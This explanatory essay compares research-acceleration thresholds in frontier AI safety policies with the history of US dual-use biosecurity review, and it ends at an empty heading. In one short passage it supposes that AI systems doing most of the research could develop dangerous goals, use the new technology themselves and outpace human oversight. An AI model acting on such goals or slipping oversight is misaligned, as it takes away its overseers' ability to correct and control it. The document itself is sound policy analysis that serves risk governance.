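# Defining thresholds for general research acceleration in frontier AI safety policies: lessons from biosecurity review

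## What a research-acceleration threshold is and what it must specify

A research-acceleration threshold is a provision in an AI company's safety policy that calls for stronger precautions when a model greatly speeds up scientific or technical research. Several of the largest AI developers have adopted one but found it hard to word, because faster research is mostly good and comes from thousands of small pieces of help, few of them alarming on their own. US officials faced a similar drafting problem decades earlier, when they tried to define which life-science experiments needed special review.

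### Frontier safety policies

These thresholds appear in frontier safety policies, which are developers' published rules for handling severe risks from their most capable AI models. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The policies began as voluntary promises, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish one, comply with it and describe the thresholds they use. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached.

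Most of the policies work in roughly the same way. The developer picks a severe harm, such as an attack with a pathogen, and works out a plausible way a model could contribute to it (a "threat model"). From this, it derives a capability threshold, which is a stated level of ability, or of effect in use, at which further safeguards or review are required. Staff test models against the threshold, usually before release and often during training. If a model reaches it, the developer tightens security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and restricts what users can get the model to do.

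Nine of the twelve policies that METR compared also had conditions for withholding a release, and eight had conditions for halting development. But companies can drop these commitments, as Williams and Freund show in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They describe how Anthropic abandoned its commitment to pause in February 2026, arguing that pausing alone would let less careful competitors take the lead.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, announced that the company's Astra model had met the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold, the higher of OpenAI's two levels. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's policy required stronger safeguards in response to that finding.

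*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do, from risk thresholds, which rest on estimates of the risk itself, and compute thresholds, which count the calculations used in training. Compute is the easiest of these to measure, and the EU's AI Act applies extra duties to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Research acceleration is hard to classify as any one of these types, because how much a model speeds up research depends on the model, who uses it, for what, and with how much computing power.

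### Why faster research counts as a risk

The companies want this capability. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, lists three main goals for the company. The first includes building an automated AI researcher, and the second is to deliver the benefits of scientific progress. In its February 2026 Risk Report, a periodic public assessment of catastrophic risk, Anthropic also expected "enormous benefits" from automated research.

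In the same report, Anthropic worried about who would get the results of accelerated research, and how suddenly. An authoritarian state with a self-reinforcing lead in AI could turn it into a lead in weapons and surveillance before anyone else could respond. AI systems that had developed dangerous goals while doing most of the research could use the new technology themselves. If AI research were accelerated, every other danger from AI could arrive sooner, including those for which companies have separate thresholds. METR similarly argues for tracking the automation of AI research because capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee them.

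This argument is about pace, since a discovery that would do little harm over twenty years, while laws and defences adjusted, might do considerable harm over two. The argument is also a forecast, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had little basis for any particular estimate and that its staff had no consensus on the likelihood. They rated the risk from the company's best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, as very low, but guessed that automated research was the threat most likely to transform the world.

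### A narrow threshold and a general one

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains a good example of a narrow threshold. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use known types of chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Because the threshold specifies the user, the weapon and the harmful act, testers can design a trial around it. In one such trial, which Anthropic reported in February 2026, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had a version of Claude Opus 4 without safeguards averaged 63%.

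The safeguards can be narrow too. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that monitor conversations and block dangerous answers in this one domain. Some legitimate scientists need those answers, but few enough that Anthropic can vet them. One large life-sciences company may have up to 10,000 exemptions, and other exemptions outside government systems number a few hundred. The narrow threshold still isn't easy to apply. Experts agree on what the open question is, but they disagree about how much hands-on skill a would-be attacker needs beyond written instructions.

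By contrast, the general threshold in the same policy concerns models that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. Over a week, such a team fixes programs, reads papers, sets up experiments, plots results and argues about what to try next. Helping with a plot raises no concern by itself, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how such tasks could add up. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, progress in AI could speed up massively even while people kept control of the overall direction.

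A filter that inspects one conversation at a time cannot detect this kind of risk, because any danger would come from the combined effect of many conversations. The company therefore has to measure the output of whole laboratories and guard against people and systems with access to the accelerated research, including its own employees. In July 2026, Anthropic conceded in its list of changes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", meaning difficult to turn into something a person can check.

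### The five parts of a review rule

Any rule that sends some research, or some AI models, to special review has to settle five matters: what it covers, what effect counts, the baseline for comparison, the standard of evidence, and who decides. If the drafters leave one out, whoever applies the rule will have to fill it in. Suppose a company adopts this invented rule:

> A model needs special review if the head of safety judges, on the best estimate from testing, that it at least doubles the number of projects our AI laboratory completes in a year, compared with the same laboratory working without AI.

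Suppose also that the company has four models. A coding model lets engineers write programs four times as fast, but the laboratory completes only 1.4 times as many projects. A chemistry model does nothing for the AI laboratory but triples the output of customers who develop batteries. A general upgrade gives the laboratory 2.2 times the output it would have without AI, which is 1.3 times what the previous model gave. An experimental model has produced unclear results, with a best estimate of 1.9 times and a plausible range of 1.5 to 3. As written, the rule covers only the general upgrade.

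| Part changed | New wording | Models that go to review |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Any laboratory, in any field | General upgrade and chemistry model |
| Effect | Doubles the speed of any research task | General upgrade and coding model |
| Baseline | Compared with the previous model | None |
| Evidence | Testing cannot rule out a doubling | General upgrade and experimental model |
| Who decides | An outside reviewer judges | General upgrade, and perhaps the experimental model if the reviewer reads the tests differently |

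**Coverage.** A threshold may cover more fields than the company evaluates. Anthropic lists energy, robotics and weapons development alongside AI, but for now evaluates only AI research, where it thinks its models are strongest and progress is easiest to assess. METR thought AI research was probably a fair early proxy for the other fields, but wanted an explicit argument for that. If research in another dangerous field accelerated first, a company evaluating only AI research could miss it.

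Research acceleration is an increase in the rate of progress, which differs from an increase in researchers' productivity. If a ten-week project involves four weeks of coding and six of waiting for experiments and thinking about them, a model that makes coding four times as fast cuts the four weeks to one. The project then takes seven weeks, so the laboratory works about 1.4 times as fast. Some drafters avoid measuring speed and use a substitution test, which asks whether AI could replace a stated group of researchers at a stated cost. This test is easier to picture, but it can miss a large acceleration that occurs while people still do part of the work.

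**Baseline.** The baseline is the rate of progress, or the state of the world, against which one measures acceleration or added risk. If each new model improves on the last by 1.3 times, comparing neighbouring models will never show a doubling, although three such steps multiply to 2.2. A fixed baseline avoids this problem but becomes harder to reconstruct as people forget how they worked without AI. Another choice is whether to compare progress with the past or with an imagined present without AI. Suppose progress has held steady for three years but would have slowed by half without AI. It has not accelerated relative to the past, but it is twice as fast as it would have been without AI. Anthropic decided in July 2026 that such a case would not meet its threshold.

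A threshold must specify its **standard of evidence**, because "shown", "likely" and "cannot be ruled out" can give three different answers from the same data. In the bioweapon trial, Claude Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 2.53, short of the 2.8 that Anthropic had set as its mark. The company gave the model stronger protections anyway, because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them. The evidence on research acceleration has been softer. Anthropic asked 16 of its staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 could, within three months, become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, and the lowest answer they could choose was a chance below 50%. METR objected that the real figure could then lie anywhere from zero to 50%. Such a survey might support "not likely", but it cannot support "very unlikely".

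A leading indicator is evidence available before faster progress shows up in finished models, such as spending on the inputs to research or an AI agent's results on research tasks. A lagging indicator, such as a new generation of models arriving in a fraction of the usual time, is usually more convincing but is available only after the acceleration has happened. Even privileged access to a company's data may not be enough to determine whether research has accelerated. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers saw extensive internal data, and much of what Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations.

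Who judges whether a threshold has been crossed can matter as much as how it is worded. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Outside review is compulsory only if the company both concludes that a model has crossed the research threshold and heavily redacts the public Risk Report, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, requests it. Williams and Freund complain that the company is in effect "grading its own homework". They also report that Anthropic argued its own earlier policy gave it a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so would trigger costly safeguards or even a pause.

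An outside reviewer can disagree with a developer about whether a model has crossed a threshold without thinking the model is more dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

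### How review rules miss their target

A rule is over-inclusive if it catches cases it was not meant to cover, and under-inclusive if it misses cases it was meant to cover. Fixing one problem often worsens the other, but a badly chosen measure can cause both. If a company measured only how much a model sped up single tasks in its own laboratory, it would end up reviewing every decent coding assistant and still miss a model that tripled the pace of weapons research elsewhere.

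More precise drafting helps only up to a point. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) compare specific rules with broad principles for regulating frontier AI. Specific rules give developers more certainty and cost less to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better, but what they require is less certain. They advised governments to begin mostly with principles, have regulators and third parties closely monitor compliance, and grow more specific over time. This advice depends heavily on the monitoring, since they assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. A company that writes a broad threshold and applies it without outside monitoring has followed only the first part of the advice.

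A rule can also widen beyond its original target after adoption, which is called scope creep. Someone may amend the rule to add a field or an organism, but scope creep can also happen with no change to the text. For example, a head of safety who fears blame for missing a dangerous model may start sending every doubtful model to review, and staff who see this may stop proposing doubtful projects.

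### Biosafety, biosecurity and the comparison with AI

Work with dangerous organisms can lead to accidents or misuse. Biosafety measures, such as sealed cabinets, filtered air and training, keep a pathogen from infecting laboratory workers or escaping. Biosecurity measures keep people from stealing the organism or using what researchers have learned to cause harm. A laboratory with excellent biosafety can still have poor biosecurity, for example if it handles a virus flawlessly but publishes a method that an attacker could follow.

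Biosecurity is the more useful comparison for research-acceleration thresholds because its rule-writers also had to decide which work needed review within ordinary, mostly beneficial research. They often had to decide before anyone knew the results, and they relied on the judgment of scientists whose own work a review might delay. They have revised their rules several times, most visibly after two bird flu papers caused alarm in 2011, so there is a record of which wordings caused problems. The comparison is weaker for Anthropic's concern that an AI system could acquire dangerous goals without anyone intending it, because that looks more like an accident than misuse.

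## 1975 to 2007: lists of pathogens and lists of worrying experiments

The first US system for reviewing biological experiments was meant to prevent accidents. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss recombinant DNA, then a new technique for joining genetic material from different organisms. Leading biologists had called for a pause in some of these experiments because they feared creating a harmful microbe by mistake. The participants agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their containment to the risk. They did not address deliberate misuse. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued the NIH Guidelines, which put this approach into practice.

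The Guidelines applied to experiments that used recombinant DNA, whatever the scientist hoped to learn. Institutions that took NIH money for such work had to set up an Institutional Biosafety Committee of local scientists and safety specialists, and a national panel, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, advised the NIH. Scientists knew whether they were using recombinant DNA, so they rarely had to wonder whether the Guidelines applied to them. But the technique was a poor guide to danger, because most recombinant work turned out to be harmless, and the NIH relaxed its requirements as the evidence came in.

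The select agent rules instead cover a government list of pathogens and toxins, called select agents, that could severely threaten public health. The anthrax bacterium is one of them. A 1996 law regulated shipments of select agents. In autumn 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to politicians and journalists, and five people died. According to *Securing Life Sciences Research in an Age of Terrorism*, in Issues in Science and Technology, government statements pointed to a US-based microbiologist who had obtained the strain from a culture collection. Congress then passed two laws, in 2001 and 2002, that went beyond shipments. They barred certain people from possessing select agents and required laboratories to register and secure their stocks.

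### Mousepox and poliovirus

An inspector can compare the contents of a freezer with a list. Two papers soon showed how much danger could lie outside the freezer.

In 2001 an Australian team reported that an altered mousepox virus, intended to control pests by making mice infertile, had instead killed them, including some that had been vaccinated. Mousepox does not make people ill and was not a select agent, but it is related to smallpox, and readers worried that someone could use the same idea to get around the smallpox vaccine. Adding mousepox to the select agent list would not have addressed this worry, which was about applying the paper's findings to a different virus.

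The following year, a team at the State University of New York at Stony Brook reported making infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA, using the published genetic sequence as a guide. Poliovirus was not a select agent either, but the method was the bigger problem. Rules on possession work best if anyone who wants a pathogen has to get it from someone who already has it. If a skilled team can build a virus from its sequence, guarding existing stocks gives less protection, even against viruses on the list.

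### The Fink report's seven classes

The National Research Council, the research arm of the US National Academies, had by then asked a committee under Gerald Fink of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to look at the problem. The result was the National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report. The committee found that no national or international body had the authority to weigh an experiment's potential for misuse against its benefits before the work began. It proposed such a review for seven classes of experiment, those that would:

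1. show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
2. make a microbe resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
3. make a pathogen more virulent (more harmful to its host), or make a harmless microbe virulent;
4. make a pathogen spread more easily;
5. change which hosts a pathogen can infect;
6. help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection;
7. help turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon.

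These classes describe what an experiment would achieve, so they can cover an organism that nobody has thought to list. The mousepox result falls into the first class. The poliovirus work fits the classes less well. The committee placed the synthesis of smallpox virus in the seventh class, weaponization, although building a virus is different from turning it into a weapon.

The classes also cover plant and animal diseases and set no minimum effect, so an experiment that makes a pathogen spread very slightly better between tomato plants falls in the fourth class. The committee left the question of minimum effects to the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which was to turn the classes into fuller guidance.

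Review would have started with the scientist stating on an existing form whether a project fell into one of the seven classes. The local biosafety committee would then check the answer and weigh the project's benefits against its dangers. It would clear most projects and refer the doubtful ones to an enlarged Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee and, if necessary, to the director of the NIH, who could refuse permission. About 400 local committees already existed, and the National Academies committee thought they should already be seeing every experiment in the seven classes. It wanted review to begin this early because scientists share results with colleagues and at conferences long before they submit a manuscript to a journal.

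The committee left decisions about publication to the voluntary judgement of scientists and journals. It opposed a new category of "sensitive but unclassified" research because it thought "inevitably general and vague categories" would frighten scientists away from useful biodefence work. Its own seven classes were arguably general and vague too, but a scientist whose project fell into one of them faced only a review and could still expect to publish.

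The government adopted only part of this. In March 2004 the Secretary of Health and Human Services chartered the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), with up to 25 voting members from biology, law, security and related fields, none of them federal employees. *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research* (Shea, 2007) lists twelve duties in the board's charter, beginning with criteria for identifying dual-use research. Local committees could refer hard cases to the board for guidance, but the board could not approve or forbid an experiment. The charter also did not create the compulsory review that Fink's committee had wanted. The US had no general policy on dual-use research until 2012, after two bird flu papers caused alarm.

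### Whether a list can keep up

In 2006 the National Academies published a second report, *Globalization, Biosecurity, and the Future of the Life Sciences*, from a committee led by Stanley Lemon and David Relman, who both also sat on NSABB. The committee argued that biology was changing too fast, and in too many countries, for a fixed list of threats to stay useful. It wrote in the report's introduction that future weapons might have dangerous but "largely unpredictable" characteristics. It advised officials to look at the properties that make a pathogen or toxin dangerous, and at how new technology could alter those properties. It also considered threats other than microbes, such as substances that disrupt the body's chemical signals.

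This weakness most affects lists of organisms, such as the select agent list. Fink's classes already describe properties, but they share some of the weakness because they cover only microbes and their products, and only experiments that the committee thought feasible at the time or soon afterwards. The committee expected its list to need considerable widening and proposed that NSABB review it periodically.

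Lists let people know in advance what the rule requires of them. A government can much more easily justify punishing someone for keeping an unregistered stock of a named bacterium than for failing to notice that a project had worrying properties. Officials can also update a list, and the law already required a review of the select agents every two years, though updates tend to follow a discovery.

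The minutes of NSABB (2007) record a related argument made to the board by Alan Pearson of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Pearson said that judging how risky a project is will always be subjective and difficult, but that identifying the projects that need such a judgement should not be. Pearson considered the board's draft criteria a step back from Fink's on this point. Separating these two tasks makes the two reports easier to reconcile. Reviewers can use a crude list to select projects for further review, and experts can then apply the broader thinking that Lemon and Relman wanted. Shea also mentions combining named pathogens with more general criteria. Such a system would still miss a dangerous project that matched nothing on the list.

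### The 2007 definition, phrase by phrase

NSABB recognized that nearly all life-science research could in principle help someone do harm, so it reserved the term "dual-use research of concern" (DURC) for the small part that deserved review. By 2007, it had defined DURC as research that, on current understanding, can be reasonably anticipated to provide knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health and safety, agriculture, plants, animals, the environment or materiel (equipment and supplies).

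"Based on current understanding" means that research is judged by what was known at the time. Nobody can fault a scientist in 2007 for missing a danger that became apparent only with a technique from 2015. But an unchanged project can become dangerous because of what other laboratories discover later. The board addressed this by having scientists reassess their work periodically.

The words "reasonably anticipated" replaced "likely". The *Working Draft of the Criteria for Identifying Dual Use Research of Concern*, which the board's chair, Dennis Kasper of Harvard Medical School, presented in March 2006, covered research if it was "likely" that others could misapply the results. "Likely" suggests a probability, presumably a fairly high one. "Reasonably anticipated" implies no particular probability and resembles the legal test for negligence, which is based on what a sensible person in that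 position should have foreseen.

Suppose a project has a 5% chance of producing a virus that spreads far more easily and a 95% chance of producing nothing of interest. The definition would support a reviewer who said that a competent virologist would foresee the dangerous result, even though it is unlikely. It would also support a reviewer who said that the reasonably anticipated result is the uninteresting one.

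It is also unclear what the scientist has to anticipate. Under the definition, the scientist must reasonably anticipate what the research will provide, and misuse need only be possible ("could be"). But when NSABB (2006) recorded the reasons for the new wording in its July minutes, it referred to reasonably anticipating the misuse. These tests differ because a scientist may be certain of obtaining a result but see no way to misuse it, or may see how someone could misuse a result that the experiment will probably never produce.

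The Australian team behind the mousepox paper had not expected to make a virus that killed vaccinated mice, but two other virologists in Canberra, Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs, wrote to the same journal that earlier research had made the result predictable. The project would have escaped review at the start if the standard were what the investigators themselves foresaw, but might not have if it were what a well-read specialist would have foreseen. Review policies also need a way to handle surprises once they happen. At the April 2007 meeting, Jo Husbands of the National Academies pointed out that the board's draft, unlike the Fink report, did not discuss unexpected results that turn up partway through a project.

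The definition's phrase "knowledge, products, or technologies" treats information the same way as organisms, which the select agent rules did not do. This addresses the mousepox problem fairly well, since the paper could meet the definition even if the virus did not.

The board used the phrase "directly misapplied" to require immediacy. Without "directly", a basic discovery about how cells recognise viruses could qualify, because someone might build on it for ten years and end up with a weapon. The board did not specify in its definition how much further work makes a misuse indirect. To exploit the mousepox result against people, someone would have had to try the idea in another virus and hope that it behaved the same way in a different host. A reviewer could count that as one step or several. In its separate guidance on publication, the board did ask whether misuse could happen immediately,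 in the near future or years later, but the definition had no such scale.

The March draft had covered results that others might misapply "inadvertently or deliberately". The board dropped those words but kept "by others", which puts the focus on people outside the laboratory. Biosafety rules continued to cover scientists' own accidents.

The board also wanted the definition to capture only broad threats, meaning threats to populations rather than individuals. The definition does not state this limit explicitly, so readers have to infer it from the list of things under threat or find it in the accompanying explanation. The government's 2012 policy, as Patterson (2012) presented it, made the limit explicit by requiring a "significant threat with broad potential consequences".

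To help people apply the definition, NSABB added seven categories of worrying result. The July 2006 version kept most of Fink's subjects but dropped weaponisation as a category. It combined evading detection with drug resistance and added two concerns: making a host population more susceptible to disease, and creating a new pathogen or bringing back an eradicated or extinct one. The poliovirus synthesis still did not clearly fit any category, because polio had not been eradicated. The categories were only prompts, and falling into one was neither necessary nor sufficient for a project to be DURC.

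The definition therefore left much to the judgement of whoever applied it, starting with the scientist in charge of the project. The March 2006 draft would have required a knowledgeable official to certify even a finding that a project raised no concern. By April 2007 the board thought that institutions could rely on the scientist's judgement in most cases, although the research administrators and biosafety specialists it had consulted warned that many scientists were ill equipped to make it. Pearson wanted mandatory regulations under which institutions would use questionnaires and independent reviewers. Kasper replied that the framework would certainly need changing, so it was better to issue it as policy than as regulation. The NSABB minutes cite the NIH Guidelines as the precedent, since they had adapted to new science partly because they were not embedded in regulation.

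The 2006 text called for all life-science research to be assessed. The board expected only a tiny fraction to be DURC but admitted that it could not estimate how much. Institutions feared they would have to build an expensive system for a handful of cases a year. One board member, Murray Cohen, worried that grant reviewers would treat a ticked DURC box as a "don't fund" box. If they did, scientists would have had a reason to leave it blank, and the board's system depended on scientists filling it in honestly.

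### The 1918 influenza virus

The board had to advise on a real case before it had a definition. In 2005 US government scientists completed the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus and rebuilt it. The virus had killed an estimated 50 million people before it disappeared. Before *Science* and *Nature* published the work that October, the Secretary of Health and Human Services asked NSABB for advice. The board, which had first met only that summer, unanimously supported publication and recommended that an editorial on the security implications accompany the *Science* paper.

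Most of the later definition fits this work easily. The result was easy to anticipate because rebuilding the virus was the purpose of the project. The scientists produced both knowledge (the sequence) and a product (the virus). The potential harm was among the broadest in the history of medicine, and "reconstitute an extinct agent" describes the experiment almost exactly. The work fits Fink's classes less neatly, though it would probably have counted as weaponisation, like the synthesis of smallpox.

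The difficult part of the definition is "directly misapplied". In *Unmasking the 1918 Influenza Virus*, Anthony Fauci and Julie Gerberding (2005) defended publication partly by arguing that the techniques were not new and that anyone with the will and means could already use them. They headed the two federal health agencies most concerned with infectious disease, so this was close to an official position. Under the definition, though, their argument counts against them, because if outsiders could readily use the techniques, a published sequence was open to fairly direct misuse.

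They seem to have meant that the papers added little to a danger that already existed. That claim depends on a baseline, and NSABB's definition doesn't have one. Reviewers applying the definition consider whether others could misuse the results, but not how much worse off the world would be than if the scientists had done nothing. The omission mattered here because the sequences of five of the virus's eight gene segments had already been published. A reviewer who considered what the last three added could reach a different answer from one who considered the whole virus.

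Even so, the 1918 work probably was DURC, and the board could consistently support publishing it. The definition only identifies research that deserves careful thought, and reviewers consider the benefits afterwards. Fauci and Gerberding said the papers could help scientists spot dangerous changes in the H5N1 bird flu then spreading in Asia, and might suggest targets for drugs and vaccines. They were too confident in calling these benefits certain and too confident in calling the risks theoretical, since nobody could yet know whether a drug or vaccine would follow.

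The board had few options because it saw the manuscripts after the virus had been rebuilt, when the arguments were about publication. Under Fink's proposal, a local committee would have considered the project before anyone rebuilt the virus, when the experiment could still be changed or abandoned. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention added the reconstructed virus to the select agent list about two weeks after the papers appeared. Laboratories that held the virus then had to register, but anyone could still read the sequence.

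## 2011 to 2014: the bird flu papers and the first US policy on dual-use research

H5N1 bird flu seldom infects people, but it has killed many of those who caught it. In 2011, scientists still did not know whether the virus could adapt to spread through the air between mammals. Two NIH-funded groups, Ron Fouchier's at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin, found that it could. Each produced mutated H5N1 viruses that passed through the air between ferrets, a common model for influenza in people. Fouchier submitted a manuscript to *Science* and Kawaoka one to *Nature*.

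That autumn, the government asked NSABB to assess how others might misuse the results and to advise on publishing them. As with the 1918 virus, the board was reviewing research that was already complete. Journals were the last check before publication, and few had prepared to review dual-use research. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey of 400 life-science journals by David Resnik and colleagues at the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences. Of the 155 that replied, 7.7% had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts, and 5.8% had reviewed such a manuscript in the previous five years. One editor had handled dual-use papers but had never heard the term.

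The board thought the general finding was important for public health, because it confirmed that H5N1 could one day cause a pandemic. But it feared that the details would let someone else make a strain that spread between mammals. In December 2011 it unanimously advised against publication unless the authors removed the details that others would need to repeat the experiments. According to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), the board also wanted a way to give the missing details to researchers with a legitimate need for them.

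### Why the board changed its advice

No such arrangement existed, and the law made one hard to create. Under a 1985 presidential directive, classification is the government's means of restricting the results of federally funded basic research, and a later order forbids classifying basic research with no clear link to national security. Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, told the board on legal advice that it had no authority to redact manuscripts. The authors could have agreed to cuts, but the missing details might then have come under export controls, and researchers could have needed a licence to share them with foreign colleagues, including those in countries where H5N1 was circulating. The Dutch government did invoke European export law, according to the 2014 commentary *H5N1*.

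In January 2012 leading influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in this kind of work. At a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva the following month, participants preferred delaying the full papers to publishing redacted ones sooner. Fouchier and Kawaoka presented unpublished data there and later revised their manuscripts. Patterson mentions one clarification, that Fouchier's virus had not been highly lethal when it spread through the air.

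NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider the revised manuscripts and hear a classified security briefing. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority did not think the papers would enable misuse in the near term, because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic (able to cause severe disease) and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would enable misuse immediately because, in their reading, the altered viruses spread between ferrets and appeared as pathogenic as the original strain. They worried less about Kawaoka's paper because his group had worked with less virulent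 strains.

This disagreement was largely about what one set of experiments had found. More precise policy wording would not have resolved it, and the experiments could not fully resolve it either, because ferrets are only a model for people.

The members also disagreed about the benefits of publishing. The majority had seen new, unpublished information about how H5N1 was evolving in the wild, and thought that knowing the mutations could help officials spot dangerous strains and choose which vaccines to stockpile. The dissenters replied that the virus might evolve differently outside the laboratory, so watching for these mutations could distract from more important ones. They added that existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible virus quickly enough to stop it spreading. The majority admitted that more research was needed before surveillance could benefit in the way it hoped,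 so the dissenters had the stronger argument in the short term. But the majority also worried that other countries might stop cooperating if the US seemed to be withholding information about a pandemic threat.

The board remained concerned, and said that Fouchier's paper should still leave out any further information that would help someone build a highly pathogenic virus that spreads through the air. But it had fewer options than in December, because the government could not require anyone to withhold the redacted material. The National Academies list this among the reasons for the new advice. Kawaoka gave Scientific American a different explanation in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, saying that the board had come to understand the work's value for public health.

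The Secretary of Health and Human Services accepted the recommendations on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. That year, *Nature*'s editors also adopted a general policy of not redacting key findings or sending them only to selected readers. Their editor-in-chief, Philip Campbell, later asked who would hold the redacted data, who would decide which readers could see it, and how a university could keep it confidential.

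The dispute weakened NSABB. Its new charter, issued in April 2012, removed its role in reviewing and advising on specific experiments that raised new or complex dual-use questions. The 2014 commentary argued that leaks and misreporting had damaged the board's credibility and that its confidentiality rules had kept members from responding. It proposed replacing the board with an autonomous presidential commission.

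### Fifteen agents and seven effects

On 29 March 2012, the day the board began its second review, the White House issued the first general US policy on dual-use research. *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) directed federal agencies to review the unclassified life-science research they conducted or funded. A project had to meet three criteria to count as dual-use research of concern (DURC).

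To fall under the policy, research first had to involve one of 15 agents or toxins. These included highly pathogenic bird flu, Ebola, the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, botulinum toxin, the two smallpox viruses and the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus. All 15 were select agents, so laboratories holding them were already subject to federal rules.

The project then had to produce, aim to produce or be reasonably anticipated to produce at least one of seven effects:

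1. making the agent's consequences more harmful;
2. disrupting immunity or a vaccine without a clinical or agricultural justification;
3. making the agent resist useful treatments or preventive measures, or evade detection;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
6. making a host population more susceptible to it;
7. creating or bringing back an extinct or eradicated agent on the list.

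Finally, someone had to judge that the project met the definition of DURC, which the government had adapted from NSABB's 2007 version. This last test excluded trivial cases, such as a tiny increase in transmissibility, which could pass the second test because the effects had no minimum size.

The H5N1 papers would easily have met the first two tests, because the virus was on the list and the scientists had set out to change how it spread. The policy would also have covered Fouchier's work in the Netherlands, because the NIH had helped pay for it.

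In February 2013, the Department of Health and Human Services added a stricter rule for H5N1 alone. It began reviewing proposals that might make the virus spread through the air between mammals before deciding whether to fund them. One criterion was that the scientists should expect to share the results widely. This moved the question of secrecy from the end of a project to the beginning, when the department could still decline to fund work whose results should not be published.

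### An invented project, step by step

The 2012 policy left review to the funders. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use* (2014), released that September and effective a year later, added a review by the institution where the research took place. Between the two policies, the division of responsibility confused even the NIH, which in August 2013 corrected a notice that had wrongly implied that institutions had to start their own reviews at once (NIH, 2013).

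Suppose a virologist at a US university has a federal grant to test a new antiviral drug on highly pathogenic bird flu and to learn whether the virus could become resistant to the drug.

Bird flu is on the list, so the virologist, as principal investigator, must notify the university's institutional review entity and give a first opinion on whether any of the seven effects applies. The entity is a committee of at least five people who between them understand the science, biosafety, biosecurity and government policy. It can be the university's existing biosafety committee with extra members, or a committee run by another institution or a company. Members who are involved in the project or have a direct financial interest in it may not take part in the review.

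The committee confirms that the project uses a listed agent and makes the final decision about which effects apply. Drug resistance seems to match the third effect, but the policy refers to resistance to "clinically" useful treatments, and doctors do not yet use this drug. If the committee decides that no effect applies, its review ends, but the virologist must keep watching for unexpected results.

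If the committee decides that the effect does apply, it assesses the risks and judges whether the project is DURC. Members might disagree, one saying no because older drugs would still work against the resistant virus, and another saying yes because the same change could plausibly defeat several drugs. Either way, the university must tell the funder within 30 days. So if the committee thinks one of the effects applies, someone outside the university hears of its finding, even if that finding is "not DURC".

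If the committee judges the project to be DURC, the university has 90 days to send the funder a draft plan for reducing the risk. The plan might involve tighter security, tests of whether other drugs still work, or an agreement about how to publish the results. The funder should approve a final version within 60 days, so the process could take five months. The resistance work should not go ahead in the meantime. The committee then reviews the plan at least once a year.

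The funder has the most power. It can refuse or end funding, ask the virologist to redact a paper voluntarily, or consider classifying the work. It also runs its own review under the 2012 policy, so it might identify the project as DURC before the university does. If it already has and a plan is in place, the university does not repeat the initial review.

A US university that takes any federal money for life-science research must review all its work with the 15 agents, so private funding would not exempt the project. The NIH would refer a privately funded case to a suitable agency. The policy would not cover a company with no federal life-science funding, although the government encouraged such companies to set up their own reviews.

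The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014) explains the origin of some of these steps. The draft policy asked investigators only to report that they were using a listed agent. Nine of 14 comments on the subject favoured having them assess the effects as well, while four objected that the assessment was subjective and that investigators lacked the expertise. Under the final policy, investigators give an opinion and the committee decides. Officials also dropped the idea of reviewing proposals before scientists applied for funding, after eight comments pointed out that most of this effort would go into projects that never won a grant.

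### How many projects the reviews identified

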